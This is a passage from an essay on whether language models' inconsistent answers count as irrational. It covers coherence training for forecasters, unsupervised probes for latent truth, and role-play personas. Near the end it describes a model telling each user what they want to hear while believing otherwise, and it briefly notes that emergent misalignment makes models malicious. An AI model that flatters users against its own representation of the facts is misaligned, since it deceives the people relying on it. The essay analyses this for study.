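Coherence is an attractive target for training because it can be checked without knowing the correct answers. It may take years to find out whether a bridge is safe, but anyone can check at once whether a model's probabilities that it is safe and that it is unsafe add up to 1. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for consistency, points out that current training mostly scores each answer separately. It suggests penalizing conflicting answers, or allowing only models whose answers meet the consistency constraints exactly. Andrews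 (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, also proposes such penalties, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have "terrible" starting probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes three of their ten consistency checks, including the one for negation. Its forecasts don't depend on the evidence, and its Brier score is 0.25 on every question.

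They also tried correcting real forecasts. Their program took a question, generated related ones, and replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the coherent set that would earn the largest guaranteed profit in bets against the originals. Repeating this made the forecasts more coherent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

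Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a second model to revise the forecasts. GPT-5.1 first searched the web and gave a probability and its reasoning for each of a group of related questions. A version of Qwen3.6 then read the whole group and revised the probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions, coherence within the group, and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 new questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

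They then removed parts of the method and compared it with simpler methods. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" refers to probabilities that should add up to 1, and "order" refers to rules like the one about the candidate's winning margin.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
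| Full method without the reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reward for coherence did not seem to make the forecasts more accurate, since the small difference between the first two rows, with and without the reward, could easily be due to chance. The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy much less, and one of them made it worse. The reasoning mattered far more, presumably because the second model could use it to tell which of two conflicting forecasts had better evidence.

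Training for accuracy can also make models more coherent. In the second row, rewarding accuracy but not coherence removed about half of the violations of sums. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on the outcomes of past events. Its violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules fell by 15% overall and by 75% for "and", though it got worse at negation. This is roughly what we would expect if Kolodny's view is right.

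Incoherence did reduce accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, however. They also scored the forecasts for the opposite of each event. A forecaster whose probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1 gets the same Brier score for both. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the opposites, scoring 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions (lower is better). After revision by the full method, it scored 0.141 on the opposites and 0.138 on the originals.

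### Looking for truth inside a model

An earlier line of research used consistency to find out what a model represents as true, even if its answers are false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the idea that few things inside a model besides truth would behave consistently under negation. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a probe to turn this activity into two numbers, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), for the probability that each answer was true. The probe never saw the correct answers. Its training only minimised the loss

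[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything. Training searches for a direction in the model's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers showed one model examples with wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The probes therefore seemed to detect something closer to the model's knowledge than to its imitation of the examples.

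Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot tell truth from other features. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.

The second term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The loss is therefore as low as it can be, whatever *h* is.

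For example, suppose someone adds "banana" or "shed" to the end of each question, and a probe responds only to that word.

| Question | Correct answer | *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? Banana | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? Banana | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? Shed | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is eight a prime number? Shed | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

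The probe has a perfect loss but is right only half the time. Less confident probes have the same problem. If *p*(yes) is 0.8 and *p*(no) is 0.3, they sum to 1.1, and reversing them to 0.2 and 0.7 gives 0.9, which is equally far from 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, after a small correction to the second term, reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would produce them, so the researchers added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the researchers instead added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency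 gave answers similar to those from Burns and colleagues' method, so the consistency condition probably contributed little.

More rules would exclude some of these features. For example, a rule that no city is in two countries would exclude the probe in the table, which puts Paris in both France and Spain. But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, because a model needs to represent what many different people believe in order to predict text, and someone's beliefs can be logically consistent and still be false.

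### Labels that support one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second condition to consistency. In their method, a model labels a set of statements as true or false without human help, and then trains on its own labels. The score for a set of labels is

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies).

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. The consistency rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right.

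In one of their examples, a model has to label four statements about which of two things is more harmless:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a programming test.

Consistency requires exactly one true statement in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels for two pairs and 2^1000 for a thousand. Mutual predictability narrows the choice, because a model given the label "true" for the second statement will predict the same label for the fourth.

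The method worked well on several tasks. Models trained on their own labels judged solutions to maths problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Burns and colleagues' method was 67.0% accurate on the maths problems and 63.0% accurate on the questions about misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules to find out which condition was responsible. Without the rules, the results were only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions. When the task was to choose the more helpful of two responses, the method nearly always failed, because it gave every statement the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability is "the most important term" and that consistency mainly prevents this kind of failure.

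People can be consistent and still inaccurate. When five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels never contradicted one another, but their estimated accuracy was 60%, compared with about 80% for the new method.

Mutual predictability resembles the positive support between beliefs that some philosophers call "coherence". Whether such support leads to truth depends on what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that training of this kind succeeds when the pre-trained model's expectations are close to the process that produced the data. Wen and colleagues found that their method fails without suitable expectations: when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

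These expectations can also lead a method to pick out a feature other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including Burns and colleagues' method and one similar to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute. One test used political statements that differed in both truth and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the question was about truth.

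In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on an artificial language used only to state that one of 200 items comes before or after another. The items stand for nothing real, so the study examined coherence where there were no outside facts to get right. After pre-training, the models' credences broke the rules of probability and logic even though their training texts were consistent.

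One possible reason is that the majority view across several texts can be inconsistent even when each text is consistent. Suppose that one text puts three items in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, another in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third in the order *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three texts put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*, but no single order can satisfy all three majorities.

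The models then trained on texts they had written themselves, and their credences gradually became more coherent. This also helped them adjust their other credences when they received new information. A model can therefore become more coherent by training on its own output, without learning anything about the world.

### Two forecasters with the same accuracy

Even a perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy would not show that consistency matters only as a means to truth. Someone who thinks honesty is right in itself can accept that honest shops make more money. Similarly, Broome and Worsnip could accept that consistent models are usually more accurate and still hold that rationality requires consistency for its own sake.

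The lack of a correlation between consistency and accuracy would not refute the argument from truth either. That argument implies that incoherent credences have a more accurate alternative, but not that every way of making them coherent leads to it. The experiments count against the more practical claim that pursuing consistency is by itself a good way to reach the truth. Yuan and colleagues' forecasts improved most when the second model had evidence about which forecasts to change.

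Their experiment also produced something close to a philosopher's test case, in which two versions of their method were about equally accurate but differed in coherence. The remaining violations were about three and a half times as large in the version without the reward for coherence. If accuracy is all that matters, there is no reason to prefer the more coherent of two equally accurate versions.

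Yuan and colleagues call consistency "often desirable in its own right", but their reason is that people cannot easily base decisions on contradictory numbers. In the philosophers' terms, this makes consistency a means to good decisions and not a direct requirement.

The preference might also have a basis in accuracy. The Brier scores in the comparison cover only the original questions, while the violations also involve the related questions. Joyce's theorem applies to a whole group of questions, so the less coherent version may have lost some accuracy on questions that the comparison did not score. A cleaner test would compare a coherent forecaster with an incoherent one that was equally accurate on every group of related questions. Researchers could build such a pair, but they could not learn from measuring the forecasts whether the incoherence was a fault in itself.

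## When a language model's inconsistency is a failure

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a bridge is safe and, a few lines later, that it is unsafe. Its developers pre-trained it on internet text, in which people disagree about bridges, and then fine-tuned it to give truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the contradiction. The model may have failed to aim at truth, which its fine-tuning required, or it may have learned the conflicting text well, which its pre-training required. Either could produce the same answers, so they do not show on their own whether the model is irrational.

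Hofweber and colleagues suggest controlling a model's pre-training text to tell the explanations apart. If that text contained no contradictions, any inconsistency in the fine-tuned model would be a failure of rationality. Ordinary training text is too vast and full of disagreement to control in this way. Hase and colleagues controlled the text in their experiment by using an imaginary world, but they did not then fine-tune their model for truthfulness.

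The aims of truth and prediction may no longer compete after fine-tuning. People use a chatbot to get answers, not to forecast what strangers would write online, so a trait that helped with prediction can be a defect in the chatbot. If truth has replaced prediction as the model's aim, the contradiction about the bridge is a fault under either explanation, and the pre-training text only explains how it arose. The aims compete only if both still apply, which Hofweber and colleagues assume.

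Anyone judging the model has four questions to answer, in this order:

1. Do the answers express the beliefs of one believer at one time?
2. Did training give the model the aim of truth?
3. Is the inconsistent set small and easy to notice, or large?
4. Does the fault lie with the model, or with its makers or the product they built around it?

If a language model's conflicting answers do not express one believer's beliefs at one time, there is no inconsistent set of beliefs to judge, although each answer may still be false or badly supported.

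### One believer at one time

People often assert inconsistent things without having inconsistent beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, describes someone who says that lichen is a type of moss and also that it is not. This person may have changed their mind, or may have lied to persuade a friend who fears fungus to go hiking. A language model can also change its answer after working something out, or output a statement that it represents as false.

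It is also unclear who the believer is when a language model expresses a belief. A company can run one model in thousands of conversations at once, and these usually share no memory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to these systems, meaning states that we can interpret as beliefs without settling whether the system has a mind. He thinks they belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, not to the model or the hardware.

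Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that even one conversation can contain several minds if the product switches models partway through. The new model cannot use the internal activity that the old one stored, so it must reread the transcript and build its own. In their example, a model writing a line to rhyme with "grab it" represents the word "rabbit" before the line begins. A different model that took over after the first two words might end the line with "habit" instead. Similarly, if a product sends one question about the bridge to a fast model and the next to a slower reasoning model, the answers can conflict even though neither model has contradicted itself.

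Chance can also lead a model to answer the same question differently each time it runs. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes such systems as role-playing a distribution of characters at once. To test how much separate runs differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which passage came before. Two runs that give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 may therefore resemble two people with the same education who have thought about a question separately. The runs were not wholly independent, though, since answers from one helped to predict decisions in another.

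### Fragmented beliefs

A single person can also keep beliefs apart. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In a 1982 paper, he explained that his beliefs had been split into overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in 1984, arguing that each of a person's actions can be guided by a coherent picture of the world even if no single picture guides them all.

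Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe two people trying to complete a crossword answer that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other has the same information but cannot get at it while doing the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent such a mind with an "access table", in which each row lists the credences that guide a person in one kind of situation. The credences within a row must be probabilistically coherent, but different rows can conflict.

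An earlier example was a model whose answers implied a credence of 0.7 that a bridge was safe and 0.55 that it was not. Its access table might look like this:

| Situation | Credence that the bridge is safe | Credence that it is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether the bridge is safe | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A user asks whether the bridge is unsafe | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the credences of 0.7 and 0.55 come from different rows.

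Elga and Rayo introduce fragments because they want rationality to require people to respect obvious implications but not ones that take a long proof to find. A single set of credences cannot meet that standard. Suppose *A*₁ obviously implies *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously implies *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ. Someone who respects every step has credences that never fall along the chain:

*cr*(*A*₁) ≤ *cr*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *cr*(*A*ₙ).

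Their credence in *A*ₙ is then at least as high as their credence in *A*₁, even if nobody could see the connection without a long proof. If a person's beliefs are fragmented, they have to respect each obvious step only when they are attending to the sentences involved.

On this theory, conflicting answers from separate conversations don't necessarily show that a model is bad at logic. But if both questions about the bridge come up together, the connection is obvious and the model's answers should be consistent. This fits Filbry and colleagues' finding that much of the incoherence in models' forecasts disappeared when all the questions were in one conversation.

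Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. The worry is serious, because a theorist who adds a new row for every odd answer can make anyone look coherent. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with too many rows would only list a person's dispositions without explaining them. Researchers can check how many rows a language model needs. Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief predicted capable models' decisions well, even when the questions were framed in a way that was new to their statistical method. Those models therefore seem to need few fragments to account for differences in framing.

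Fragmentation explains how someone can have inconsistent beliefs, but it does not automatically excuse the inconsistency. Worsnip would still say that Lewis's beliefs clashed while he kept them apart. Johnston is more lenient and thinks that some inconsistencies are not worth the effort of resolving, such as conflicting beliefs about welding that someone who will never weld picked up at a lecture. A conflict about whether a bridge is safe is clearly worth resolving. Lewis could resolve his own conflict by thinking about his three beliefs together, but a model may never consider its separate conversations together, so its developers may have to find the conflict.

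### Roles and personas

A model that plays a character may say things that it does not represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe to measure how far the model represented the characters' false beliefs, such as the belief that light travels through an invisible ether, as true. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model defended the beliefs only 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character.

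More intensive training, which included having the model describe itself in character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. This raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. A model can therefore play a role without changing what it represents as true, but some kinds of training do change it.

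Conversation alone may have a similar effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B a transcript in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The model's representations of basic scientific facts hardly changed, but its representations of questions on the transcript's topic, such as whether it has conscious experiences, reversed, so that answers the researchers counted as false now looked true. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

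The model's beliefs may have changed during the conversation, or the researchers may have measured what is true according to the role rather than what the model believes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that examine a model's internals are too fragile to settle such questions unless researchers also test its behaviour in many settings. Sturgeon and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind when they challenged the model, and for the historical roles, the results broadly agreed with the probe's.

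Beckmann and Butlin distinguish superficial roles from personas, which are stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant's. They suggest that a model contains contradictory patterns of inference and that its persona determines which are active. This leads them to propose two new accounts of who the believer is. The first is that a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. The second is that everything a model does as the assistant, in any conversation, belongs to one mind.

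An objection to the first proposal is that the new persona has access to everything that came before. It may be more natural to say that one mind has changed its character, just as the railway worker Phineas Gage was still the same man after a brain injury changed his personality. This dispute makes little difference to questions of consistency. If the persona changes between two conflicting answers, the believer has either been replaced or changed its mind, and either way no one holds both beliefs at once. The second proposal matters more, because it can make a single believer responsible for conflicting answers in different conversations.

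### Aim, size and responsibility

Even if one believer gave both answers, Hofweber and colleagues would call that believer arational unless its training gave it the aim of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein would instead look at the believer's representations and how it uses them.

The size of the set matters because only a large inconsistent set can consist entirely of nearly certain beliefs. But even in a small set, an inconsistency can be hard to find. Gottlob Frege based his theory of arithmetic on a handful of axioms and did not see that they led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. In Steinberger's terms, a believer who misses a hidden inconsistency can fall short of an ideal without deserving blame.

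A model's makers partly determine which contradictions it can detect. They decide how much it reasons before answering, what information it can use from other conversations and which model receives which question. For example, more reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent in Gu and Chen's test. A company that limits reasoning to save money bears some responsibility for the resulting contradictions.

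### Four cases

Four cases show where the philosophical positions agree and where they differ:

- **One conversation:** A model says "yes" when a user asks whether a bridge is safe and "yes" when the user asks whether it is unsafe. Nothing happens in between to change its mind.
- **Two users:** One user hopes to drive across the bridge, and another is campaigning to close it. In separate conversations, the model tells each what they want to hear.
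- **Fictional role:** A user asks the model to play a muddled engineer, who says that the bridge is safe and that it is not.
- **1,000 answers:** A model answers 1,000 factual questions, is 99% confident of each answer, and adds that some of them are wrong.

The table assumes that training gave the model the aim of truth and that, outside the fictional role, its answers express beliefs.

| Position | One conversation | Two users | Fictional role | 1,000 answers |
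|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible reason | At fault: with only two beliefs, nothing outweighs the reason to be consistent | No inconsistency if each conversation is a separate believer | No fault: the lines are not beliefs, so the reason does not apply | No fault: the likelihood of some error outweighs the reason |
| Direct requirement | Irrational: the two beliefs clash | Irrational only if one believer gave both answers | No fault: the requirement covers beliefs, not lines in a story | Irrational under a strict ban, but not on Worsnip's view |
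| By-product of evidence | Irrational: no evidence supports both answers | At least one answer lacks support, unless the users provided evidence | No fault: a line in a story needs no evidence | Irrational for Kiesewetter, who thinks the evidence cannot support the whole set |
| Means to truth | At least one answer must be false | At least one answer must be false, whoever believes it | No fault: a fictional line can be false without being a mistake | At least one belief is false, but dropping them all would lose many true ones |
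| No general requirement | Irrational: both answers cannot be more than 50% probable | At least one answer is too improbable to believe, unless the users provided evidence | No fault: nobody believes the lines | Rational: every belief is very probable |

If we judge beliefs by evidence or truth, we assess each one separately, so we can find fault in the case of the two users without deciding who the believer is. A direct requirement of consistency covers only beliefs that one believer holds together. The model has broken that requirement if the assistant is the same mind in every conversation, as Beckmann and Butlin's second proposal allows, but not if each conversation is a separate believer.

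The evidence may also differ between the conversations. A report that an inspector has just closed the bridge is evidence about whether it is safe, but a user's hope that it is safe is not. Two models with the same training could reasonably reach different conclusions if only one had read the report.

The model may not believe what it tells the two users, either. Herrmann and Levinstein say that fine-tuning on users' ratings makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If the model represents the bridge as unsafe in both conversations, its beliefs are consistent and its fault is dishonesty. But pressure from users may also change what a model believes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compared beliefs that were equally strong but differed in how well they held up across the model's wider system of beliefs. In 83% of the combinations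 of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them. We would have less reason to expect this pattern if models were only changing their words to please people.

The 1,000 answers are a version of the preface paradox. If the answers are independent, a model that is 99% confident of each should expect about ten mistakes, so its admission of error is reasonable. But if it claimed to be 99.9999% confident of each, Field's inequality would require it to be nearly certain that they were all right, and the admission would conflict with its own credences.

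Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, argues that the rational beliefs in the preface paradox are not inconsistent. A defender of fragmentation might say that the model relies on one fragment when it answers a question about chemistry and on another when it considers its overall record. This is most plausible if the questions come up in separate conversations, and less plausible if the model adds its admission at the end of a list of all 1,000 answers.

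The admission may also be a stock phrase. If the model gives the same warning after adding two and two, the warning probably does not express a belief about these particular answers. A better test would be to ask the model to estimate how many of these answers are wrong.

### Irrational, or not working as intended?

Hofweber and colleagues note that people sometimes call an AI system "rational" just because it does what it is supposed to do. In that thin sense, any malfunction is a failure of rationality, and a toaster that burns the bread is irrational. In the sense that matters to the debate about consistency, a system is rational or irrational because of its beliefs and how they relate to one another, so the toaster is not irrational.

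A language model can fail in the same way even if it does have beliefs. Suppose a novelist asks for a careful, reliable engineer as a character, and the model accidentally writes one who contradicts himself about a bridge. The novelist has reason to complain about the writing, but the model need not believe anything the engineer says. A product that switches between two models can also give users contradictory advice even though each model's beliefs are consistent.

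A model can also work as intended while many of its beliefs go against the evidence. For example, a company might want a chatbot that agrees with every user, and might achieve this by training a model that really comes to believe whatever its current user hopes is true.

The distinction affects what developers should fix. If a model correctly believes that the bridge is unsafe but agrees with a user who says it is safe, training it to have more consistent beliefs will not help, because its beliefs are already consistent. Its developers need to stop rewarding it for agreeing with people.
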